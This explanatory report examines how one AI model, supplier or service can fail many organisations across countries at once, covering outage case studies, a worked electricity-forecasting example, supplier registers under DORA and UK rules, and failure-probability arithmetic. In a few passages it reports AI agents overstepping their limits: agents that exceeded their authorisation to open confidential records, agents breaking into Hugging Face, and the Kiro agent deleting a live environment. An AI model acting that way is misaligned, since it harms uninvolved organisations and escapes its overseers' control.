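# AI failures that hit many organisations and countries at once: why they are hard to contain and how to coordinate the response

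## How one AI fault reaches many organisations and countries

A shared AI failure occurs when one fault affects several organisations at once because they rely on the same AI model, supplier or underlying service. A hospital, a bank and an electricity network may have no dealings with one another but still buy software that uses the same model. If that model starts to produce wrong results or stops working, all three are affected within minutes, even though none of them made a mistake.

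Engineers use the term common cause for a single fault that makes several systems fail. Two systems that each fail independently on one day in a hundred fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days. If one fault takes down both, they fail together as often as that fault occurs. This has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals worldwide. The stakes are highest in critical infrastructure, meaning services whose interruption would seriously harm the public, such as power, health care, payments, transport and communications.

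Failures that happen within days of each other do not necessarily share a cause. In November 2026, outages struck technology companies, banks, airlines and the US National Security Agency within days of each other. Nikesh Arora, who runs the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that this was "not a coincidence". But Business Standard reported that US officials had no evidence linking the incidents, and the agency attributed its own disruption to scheduled maintenance. Rediff's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude face outages; AWS also hit* describes overlapping outages of the three chatbots on 3 September 2026, but their timing does not prove a shared cause either.

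A better test is whether the other organisations would have escaped if the fault had never arisen at the common source. If twenty hospitals each misconfigure their own scan-reading program, they have twenty local failures that need twenty repairs, even if the failures happen close together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar standard to arguments about far worse outcomes, which must explain both the initiating failure and how it spreads. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. A proven fault at a supplier therefore does not show that it caused the trouble at a particular customer, which may have been running another version of the software or had a fault of its own that day.

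### The chain of dependence

The organisations between a computer chip and a member of the public form a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a graph. Each organisation is a node, and a link runs from one to another when the first supplies something the second needs, such as chips, computing power, data or a model. The supplier is upstream and the recipient downstream. A supplier's descendants are all the organisations that can be reached by following the links away from it, so a fault in what it supplies could reach any of them. Whether it does depends on how much they use the service and whether they have a substitute.

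To find the links, the researchers started from 36 developers of large models and used a program to search public documents from November 2022 onwards. The program identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. The map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals and coverage is densest around the large developers, so a hospital several links downstream may well be missing.

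A provider is a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others. A vendor builds a provider's model into a product that it sells. An operator, such as a hospital, bank or electricity network, uses the resulting system in its own service; EU law calls it a deployer. For example, when a nurse uses a program to summarise a patient's notes, the vendor's program sends the notes to the provider's model, which runs on machines that the provider rents from a cloud company, and the summary returns the same way. People at each link know different things and can take different actions. The operator's main resource is its fallback, the manual or automated way of working that it uses when its AI system is unavailable or not trusted.

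| Link | What people there can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing site and cloud service | Load, broken machines and network traffic, but seldom the purpose a model serves | Hardware, capacity and the routing of traffic |
| Provider | The model, its updates and its overall performance, but little of what follows from an output | The model, in every version that the provider hosts |
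| Vendor | Its own product and its customers' complaints, but not the inside of the model | The model and version that the product uses, checks on the output, and any copies the vendor holds |
| Operator | The effect on its own service | Whether staff act on the output or go over to the fallback |
| Public | The harm or inconvenience, often without knowing that AI played a part | Very little, beyond making a complaint |

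The vendor's limited view of the model makes predictions harder to explain and risks harder to detect. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a developer that must explain each of a product's predictions but cannot probe a supplier's model as it could one built in-house. The developer has to assemble its explanation from those that others provide. Commercial confidentiality adds to the problem. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so they may not appear until the operator uses the system.

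The links can also run in more than one direction. Cen and colleagues point out that a cloud company may also train models and sell applications. An AI provider may depend on another company's office software.

### Four routes from one fault to many organisations

A fault spreads most simply when a shared service stops working. On 12 November 2026, users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports the company's account. In July, a software fix had introduced a defect into a gateway, a group of servers that handles incoming connections, but it had no visible effect for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Microsoft's meeting program Teams moved automatically onto the same gateway, which already had nearly 14% of its capacity offline.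 Servers began to lock up at the busiest time of the US day. Microsoft's systems sent their work to the remaining servers, which then locked up too, and in less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hours-Long Microsoft Outage Disrupts Businesses, Governments Globally* (2026) reports that some organisations went back to fax machines and at least one bond repurchase in Europe stopped. The outage also impaired Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and the connectors through which products from OpenAI and Anthropic, two large AI providers, read a user's Microsoft mail. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. The AI products were disrupted because they relied on the same service as other users.

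A service can also stop without a technical fault. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June 2026, that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Fable 5 was available again from 1 July, after 18 days, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*.

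A shared model can also keep running but give the same wrong output everywhere. This leads to correlated errors, which means that different systems make errors on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rates a loan applicant as a bad risk. She may still get a loan from one of two other banks if they use different models, but if all three use the same model, they will all refuse her. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their work as follows: when institutions share a model, their errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears.

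A fault affecting a shared model can reach customers of several companies, though to very unequal degrees. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's computing systems that degraded the output of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One of them sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. It also reached customers who bought the model through cloud companies, but affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those platforms. Switching to another developer's model may not remove the exposure either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they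 seem to process information in similar ways.

A fault can also spread when one system's error becomes another system's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose personnel software must coordinate with programs that open computer accounts and set up pay. If the personnel software gets a new employee's details wrong, both of the other programs can act on the mistake. The paper covers a single organisation that controls all its systems. When the systems belong to different organisations, nobody controls them all, and the first error may be hard to find. In some cases there is no first error, as with the pricing programs in the German fuel market that *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes. Those programs reacted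 to each other until prices rose, without any explicit agreement.

They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses the same event as an example of trading programs moving in step because they followed similar rules. The two explanations are compatible, because similar programs make the same move and each then reacts to the others' moves.

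The remaining route leads to organisations that never chose to use the AI system. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or opening files on other computers. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described incidents in which agents under research and evaluation exceeded their authorisation and opened business records containing personal and confidential information. Business Standard reports that the organisations noticed nothing and learned of the access only when the AI providers disclosed it. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is another example. Such cases stretch the definition of a shared AI failure, since the victims do not rely on the provider for anything. But they resemble other shared failures in the way that matters for a response, because one company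 controls the cause and the harm appears elsewhere.

### Four difficulties for any response

A shared failure harms many organisations at the same time, so they are less able to help each other than they would be in a local one. During the Microsoft outage, complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults, came from 74 countries and territories in about an hour. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* shows reports rising tenfold in the United Kingdom, India and New Zealand within twelve minutes. Spare staff, replacement equipment and the supplier's support lines are then in demand everywhere at once. Insurers face a similar problem, because they normally use premiums from customers who suffer no loss to pay those who do. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley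 are looking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks.

No single party sees all the harm an AI fault causes, or every step that led to it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for escalating AI incidents to international level on ten incidents. They found a class of cases in which the developer sees the dangerous event but not the damage, which happens outside its systems. An operator sees the damage but not the event. These gaps can delay a diagnosis for weeks, as they did with the Claude faults of 2025. Users complained from early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Regulators,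 like developers, also struggle to follow the full range of applications that one model supports, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The party harmed by a failure is often unable to repair it. A doctor's surgery that loses its email cannot restart Microsoft's servers. Anthropic first deployed its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025 but did not complete the rollout on Amazon's platform until 18 September, and customers there could not speed it up. Operators know which of their services are affected but have little control over the cause, while the provider has that control but may not know whose need is most urgent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility afterwards, but it does not give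 a hospital access to the provider's systems during the failure.

Finally, a government's legal authority stops at its borders, but using that authority can affect people in other countries. The US government could give orders to Anthropic because the company is American. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, remarked that customers in Britain also lost Fable 5 when the company switched it off. A British regulator can instruct a British hospital to stop using a model, but it has far less power over a foreign company that runs the model and may have no way to learn what that company knows. Gomez and colleagues therefore include among their criteria whether containment (stopping a failure from spreading or continuing before anyone has repaired its cause)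 requires international coordination.

### The forecasting case

The forecasting case is an invented example that combines all four difficulties. One provider develops an AI model. Three vendors build it into software that forecasts electricity demand, and 20 network operators in France, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States use that software. At 09:00 UTC, mid-morning in Europe and early morning on the US east coast, an update to the model makes every forecast 6% too low.

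Operators use demand forecasts to estimate how much electricity customers will use in the coming hours, and arrange generation to match. The software now predicts 9,400 megawatts when the true demand will be 10,000. If an operator relies on that figure, it arranges 600 megawatts too little and has to find the difference at short notice from reserves or neighbouring networks.

Operators are used to forecast errors, and staff in one control room could easily blame the weather. But across 20 operators, ordinary errors would make some forecasts too high and others too low, and a network with spare power could sell it to one that had run short. Here all the errors are in the same direction, so an operator in Germany that turns to France or Poland for extra power may find the operators there looking for it too. The American networks have no electrical connection to the European ones and, in this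 case, share only the model with them.

Fourteen of the operators use the provider's hosted model, which runs on machines the provider controls. The other six use fixed copies, which the vendors hold and which stay the same until someone installs a new version. Those copies received the same update, so they did not protect the six operators as they would have on the old version. The provider can correct 14 forecasts by restoring the earlier version of its hosted model. It cannot access the other six operators' copies, which only the vendors can replace.

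## What AI adds to the failures of shared software

Most of the forecasting case would be the same if the provider sold weather data instead of an AI model. One wrong set of temperatures could also make 20 forecasts too low on the same morning, and the operators would be no better able to correct it. Because of such similarities, sceptics doubt that shared AI failures are new. Cloud services, operating systems and security tools have caused failures in many countries where AI played no part. The sceptics see an AI model as one more technology that organisations buy from outside, and think existing rules for outsourced technology can cover it.

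### Failures that needed no AI

Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, had a worldwide failure on 18 November 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) traces it to a database change. Cloudflare uses a list of features to tell human visitors from bots, and the query that fetched this list began returning duplicates. The list outgrew a limit of 200 items, and the newer version of the company's traffic software responded with errors. The failure made several Vietnamese newspapers unreachable and disrupted the social network X and ChatGPT, according to Việt Nam News' *Vietnamese news sites resume operations after Cloudflare outrage* (2025). Cloudflare's bot detection uses some machine learning, but the fault arose in the query that supplied its data.

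Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a large outage in October 2025 that the company blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Manual errors can do as much damage. In 2023 every airport in the United States shut down when the system that warns pilots of hazards failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

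So a fault can cross sectors and borders without AI. But existing procedures may work less well when the fault lies in a model, because people may find it harder to notice or explain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on how organisations respond to computer incidents. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, NIST's report on a workshop with more than 400 participants warns that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to super intelligence, the term that US federal documents now use for AI of any capability. NIST still plans to extend its existing guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It has set no deadline for either.

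### Five proposed differences

An AI model can fail without its users noticing, unlike an email service that stops. A model that forecasts 9,400 megawatts instead of 10,000 still returns a number in the usual format at the usual time, so no alarm sounds. According to NIST's report, a system can be technically secure and still do harm through incorrect outputs. Ordinary software can also be wrong without raising an error. Cloudflare's newer traffic software returned errors when it received an overlong list, but the older version classified every visitor as a bot.

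Even so, the difference in degree is large. An accountant can check a payroll program against the tax rules, but a network operator can't check a demand forecast until the hour arrives, and a summary of a patient's notes has no single correct version to check it against. The Claude faults of 2025, for example, were mistaken for normal variation for weeks. Of the five differences, this one has the best evidence from AI systems in everyday use.

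AI systems also change their behaviour after an update, sometimes in ways that engineers struggle to reproduce. Other software can do this too, as Microsoft's outage of November 2026 showed. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company's tests missed the defect because the test laboratories used different traffic and weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Once the outage began, Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse the change, which was already months old, International Business Times UK reports.

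Microsoft's engineers could identify the faulty code and replace it. An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there may be no faulty line to find. Many models also run with some deliberate randomness, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. AI therefore adds most to the difficulty of explaining a change in behaviour, and much less to the risk that an update will cause one.

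Organisations in unrelated sectors already depend on Windows and Microsoft's email service, so their shared dependence on one general AI model is the weakest argument that AI adds something new. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists cancelled operations in British hospitals, trouble in the courts of Singapore and the Philippines, and late quarterly results at Richemont, a luxury goods group. A general model's failures would produce more varied symptoms. Everyone who loses email notices the same problem, but a faulty model might underestimate demand in one place and leave an allergy out of a patient's summary in another. The people who notice these errors would have no reason to compare them.

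Accidents in ordinary software can already unfold too fast for people to handle manually, so speed does not set AI apart there. During the FAA's failure of November 2026, its network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and no technician could have answered them one by one. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that failures of AI agents may also outpace human responders. The evidence that AI adds speed is stronger for deliberate attacks. Business Standard reports that CERT-In described a criminal campaign in which AI tools cut the time between first access and damage from days to a few hours.

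Agents that act across organisations are the most novel of the five. Microsoft's outage reached organisations that used its services or dealt with someone who did, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any such connection. Worms, a type of malicious program, have spread uninvited between organisations since the 1980s, but they follow steps that their authors wrote, while an agent can work out steps that nobody planned. Evidence is still limited. The Hugging Face break-in and the cases that CERT-In described all arose in research or evaluation, and none involved an agent that a hospital or bank was using in its own service. NIST plans separate voluntary principles for agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, which suggests that its current guidance does not cover them well.

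### The Kiro disruption

Even inside one company, people can disagree about what an agent contributed to a failure. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS has not published its internal report.

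Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage at AWS, which Amazon says never happened.

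These accounts differ mainly over which step to call the cause. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require a second person to review its changes. Amazon made such reviews mandatory afterwards. A person with those permissions could also have deleted the system, as the FAA's contractors deleted their files in 2023. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent treated it as a reasonable way to do its task. Without the internal report, outsiders cannot tell whether a competent engineer would have done the same.

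An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case as an AI malfunction. The entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, adds little evidence, because an AI system wrote it and a notice says it does not represent the OECD's official views. On either account, this was a small failure of one service. It is evidence about how companies supervise agents, but it does not show that an agent can bring down many organisations at once.

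### The failures of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large organisations suffered failures that many people suspected had a common cause, perhaps an AI system. None of the five has attributed its failure to an AI system.

Microsoft's outage came first and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Besides the dormant defect and the overload, the company's full report identifies a separate safeguard that failed to confine the problem to one group of servers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

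On 13 November the FAA stopped flights across the United States. The trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern Time and air traffic resumed at 8:15 pm. Radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Carriers cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all of them because of the stop.

The FAA's first explanations kept changing. On 1 December its head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the preliminary findings, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. This set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line, and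 the signals spread through the network.

L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, says it worked as intended, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The dispute is about routers and procedures, and Duffy said that the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, played no role, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports.

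JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November, from the morning until about 6:30 pm Eastern Time. The bank blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the disruption to software the bank had released earlier that day. Payments to and from Chase accounts were slow, and customers of other banks complained too, so it looked as if several banks were failing at once. The other banks that commented said their own systems were working.

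Apple's failure followed on 17 November, when people could not reliably sign in to iCloud, its online storage service, for about four and a half hours. Apple restored its last consumer services by 10:46 pm GMT. International Business Times UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay* notes that Apple blamed an internal update but did not say which system it had updated. The update also disrupted Apple's shops around the world and the internal website its staff use to track outages, according to The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems*.

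On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost the internal network that its staff use to exchange classified information. Disruption continued for three days, and the agency was close to normal by 20 November, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

No independent body has examined the five failures together. The US government had a Cyber Safety Review Board for serious cyber incidents, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and the seats are still empty (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). The affected organisations have mostly investigated themselves, so the evidence against an AI cause varies in strength. The evidence is good for the FAA failure, which the agency, its contractor and Congress have all investigated, and for the Microsoft failure,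 of which the company has published a full account. It is weaker for Apple, which has given only a sentence or two of explanation.

### Urgent patches as an indirect route

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a less direct role for AI. He argued that AI finds security flaws across huge numbers of systems very quickly, so companies and agencies have to install fixes immediately, and often all at once, on systems that weren't built for that pace. On this account, the hurried repair of a real flaw causes the outage, without any AI system malfunctioning.

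The PHP vulnerabilities of 21 October 2026 show how such a failure can begin. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in it, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found them independently, also with the help of AI models. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP's developers kept them secret while they prepared a fix, but details leaked on 20 October. The fix came out the next day, and attacks began within hours of the leak, according to International Business Times UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026).

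Much of the disruption that day was deliberate, because security agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect their systems, and many disconnected. The Dutch national digital identity service, DigiD, and the websites of French local government went offline, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Belgium's foreign ministry also closed its sites, although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) also lists the Port of Rotterdam and numerous Dutch hospital websites as offline.

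The flaws had been in PHP for decades, so AI did not create them. But researchers at Wiz told Help Net Security (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) that showing how an attacker could exploit them took a chain of steps close to the limit of what people can manage, and that AI models made this much easier. Worldwide rushes to patch software have also happened before. An engineer at the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, compared the episode to Heartbleed, a flaw that set off a similar rush in 2014. Such rushes may be becoming more frequent, however, as the number of software vulnerabilities found in 2026 was on course to be about double the previous year's record.

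Waiting to install a patch is also becoming more dangerous. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Google says that some now use AI tools to do this for each new patch and build an attack, without human involvement. Organisations that once had time to test a patch before installing it may have to choose between installing it untested and leaving the flaw open.

When many organisations patch at once, failures can cluster even if each installation is no riskier than before. Suppose 5,000 organisations install a patch and one installation in 500 goes wrong, so ten services fail. If the organisations spread the work over 50 weeks, one service fails every five weeks on average, and specialists can deal with them one at a time. If they all install the patch in the same week, all ten fail that week. Rushing may also cause more failures, because it leaves less time for testing.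 This would not be a shared AI failure by the definition used so far, because the organisations have PHP in common. But they would compete for the same help, much as they would in one.

The NSA's outage is the only November failure with good evidence for this route. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched PHP, and several sources confirmed to CBS News that the two were linked (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The agency's reference to routine maintenance is compatible with this, since patching is maintenance, though "routine" is a poor description of an emergency patch. Clayton placed the PHP update about ten days before the outage, but the fix had been available for 27 days. His account supports Warner's point about the strain of patching better than it supports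 the idea of a single frantic day.

The same explanation does not fit the FAA or Microsoft. L3Harris was replacing telecommunications equipment, and Microsoft's defect dates from July, before Calif found the PHP flaws. The technician's first attempt in Arkansas was on 21 October, the day of the PHP fix, but that was a coincidence. JPMorgan's release and Apple's update could have contained urgent patches, but neither company has said so. *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) relays a report in which three unnamed sources say that bank executives privately blamed a rush to fix flaws found by AI. This is reason enough to ask the banks, but it does not establish the cause.

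Officials' denials contradict Warner less than the headlines suggested. Clayton denied that there had been a cyberattack or coordinated action by another state, but in the same remarks he attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Warner and the officials disagree over how far that explanation applies outside the NSA.

Some experts thought that so many failures in a few days could not be chance. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or other dependency, possibly AI. Judging that requires knowing how many systems fail in an ordinary week. Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave the closest available answer on 18 November. His team had compared a week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found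 them up only "a little bit", MeriTalk (2026) reports.

Karas's finding is evidence against the idea that hurried patching had already caused widespread failures. But he was apparently describing only the week before he spoke, which would leave out JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA. The number of outages across the internet is also a poor guide to their size, and it might not include outages on a classified network that isn't connected to the internet.

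## Finding shared dependencies and estimating joint failure

Marlin suspected that a shared supplier caused the failures of November 2026. To check a suspicion like that, investigators need to know which suppliers the affected organisations share. Each organisation can list the companies it pays, but usually not all the companies that those suppliers pay in turn. A shared AI model often comes from a company at that second level or further down.

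### From one operator's list to a pooled register

An operator does best to start with the services it can't interrupt. For each one, staff list the software it relies on and ask the vendor which AI model the software uses, which version, where the model runs and who can change it. The vendor has to ask the model's provider some of these questions, and the provider may have to ask its cloud company. The list also needs data sources, because two unrelated models that use the same faulty weather data will both forecast the wrong demand.

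Even a complete list of an operator's dependencies doesn't show concentration, the degree to which many organisations depend on few suppliers. In the invented forecasting case, suppose the three vendors serve eight, seven and five operators. Each operator can correctly list its vendor and the provider's model without knowing that 19 others list the same model. Someone has to combine the lists to find this out, and the result depends on how far down the supply chain they look.

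| What the regulator combines | Suppliers that appear | Most operators relying on one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's contracts | One vendor | 1 |
| All 20 operators' contracts | Three vendors | 8 |
| The same contracts and the vendors' own suppliers | Three vendors and one provider | 20 |

A regulator that pooled only the contracts would conclude that one supplier's failure could affect eight operators at most. The true figure is 20.

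Organisations that buy from different companies may also depend on the same model. One bank might buy Claude from Anthropic, another through Amazon and a third through Google, and a register of suppliers would list three companies. The banks would share any flaw in the model, but not every flaw in the computers that run it, as the unequal effects of the Claude faults in 2025 showed. A register therefore needs to record the model's name and version as well as the company that hosts it.

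Financial regulators in the EU already pool lists of suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms from banks and insurers to crypto-asset companies to keep a register of their contracts with third-party providers of information and communications technology (ICT). These include any outside company that supplies the firms with cloud computing, software, data analytics or network infrastructure, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. For services that support critical functions, the register must also list the subcontractors.

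The firms submit their registers to their supervisors, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets then use the pooled data to decide which suppliers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) lists their criteria: a supplier's importance to the whole system, its role in the firms' critical functions, and how easily the firms could replace it. A supplier they judge critical can object in writing before the decision is final.

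### Which suppliers regulators supervise

In November 2025 the EU authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each company and can examine its security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors. The power to examine subcontracting matters for AI because a bank's own register may become unreliable several subcontractors down the supply chain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over foreign cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

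Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury chooses them, generally on the financial regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The regulators can demand information from them, assess their resilience and make rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data and payment services, among other things. The Treasury expects the number of designated companies to remain small, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock,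 Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

Neither list includes a company that specialises in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but being on the British list doesn't automatically bring those models under supervision, because the oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on.

Regulators expect this to change. In early December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies were interested in the regime and would probably meet its criteria in future, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland thought it was only a matter of time. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. After the July designations,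 the committee added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expands, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Waiting until banks depend on AI for critical work is reasonable only if the registers show when they do. A bank that buys fraud-detection software may depend on an AI provider with which it has no contract. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 economies, named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the financial system. A year later, it found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this reliance, partly because they lacked comparable data.

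Both regimes are also limited to finance. If a hospital, a bank and an electricity network use the same model, only the bank's entry reaches a financial regulator. None of the 20 network operators in the forecasting case would appear in a DORA register.

### What a common cause does to the odds

A register shows which operators share a supplier, but not how much the sharing adds to the risk. As a rough illustration, suppose n = 20 operators each have a probability p = 0.02 of a serious AI failure in any year, so an average of np = 0.4 fail per year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 20 fail in the same year is 0.02²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴.

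Now suppose that a tenth of each operator's failures come from a fault in a model that all 20 share. Each operator's probability of 0.02 then consists of 0.002 from the shared fault and about 0.018 from faults of its own. The average is still about 0.4 failures a year, but the shared fault makes all 20 operators fail together about once in 500 years. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor and use the same method for backup pumps and generators that a single flood or design error could disable.

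The operators could hardly tell the difference from their own records. Years without any failure would be slightly more common with the shared fault, at 69% instead of 67%, because some failures would fall in the same year. The shared fault would have only a 2% chance of appearing in ten years of records. A long record without a joint failure is therefore weak evidence that no common cause exists.

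If 50 unrelated groups of operators each had a shared supplier of this kind, one of the groups would fail completely about every ten years, even though any given group would do so only once in 500 years. The estimated rate is proportional to the share of failures caused by the shared fault, assumed here to be a tenth. If the shared fault caused half of all failures, the 20 operators would fail together once in 100 years, and if it caused one in a hundred, once in 5,000.

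Nobody has a reliable figure for this share in AI systems. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That third can't replace the tenth, because a supplier's failure may affect only one of its customers.

The effect of shared faults also appears in the variance, which measures how far the yearly number of failures tends to stray from its average. Count each operator as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The count for one operator has variance p(1−p). If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two operators, each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). There are n(n−1) pairs when each is counted in both orders, so the variance of the total is:

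np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

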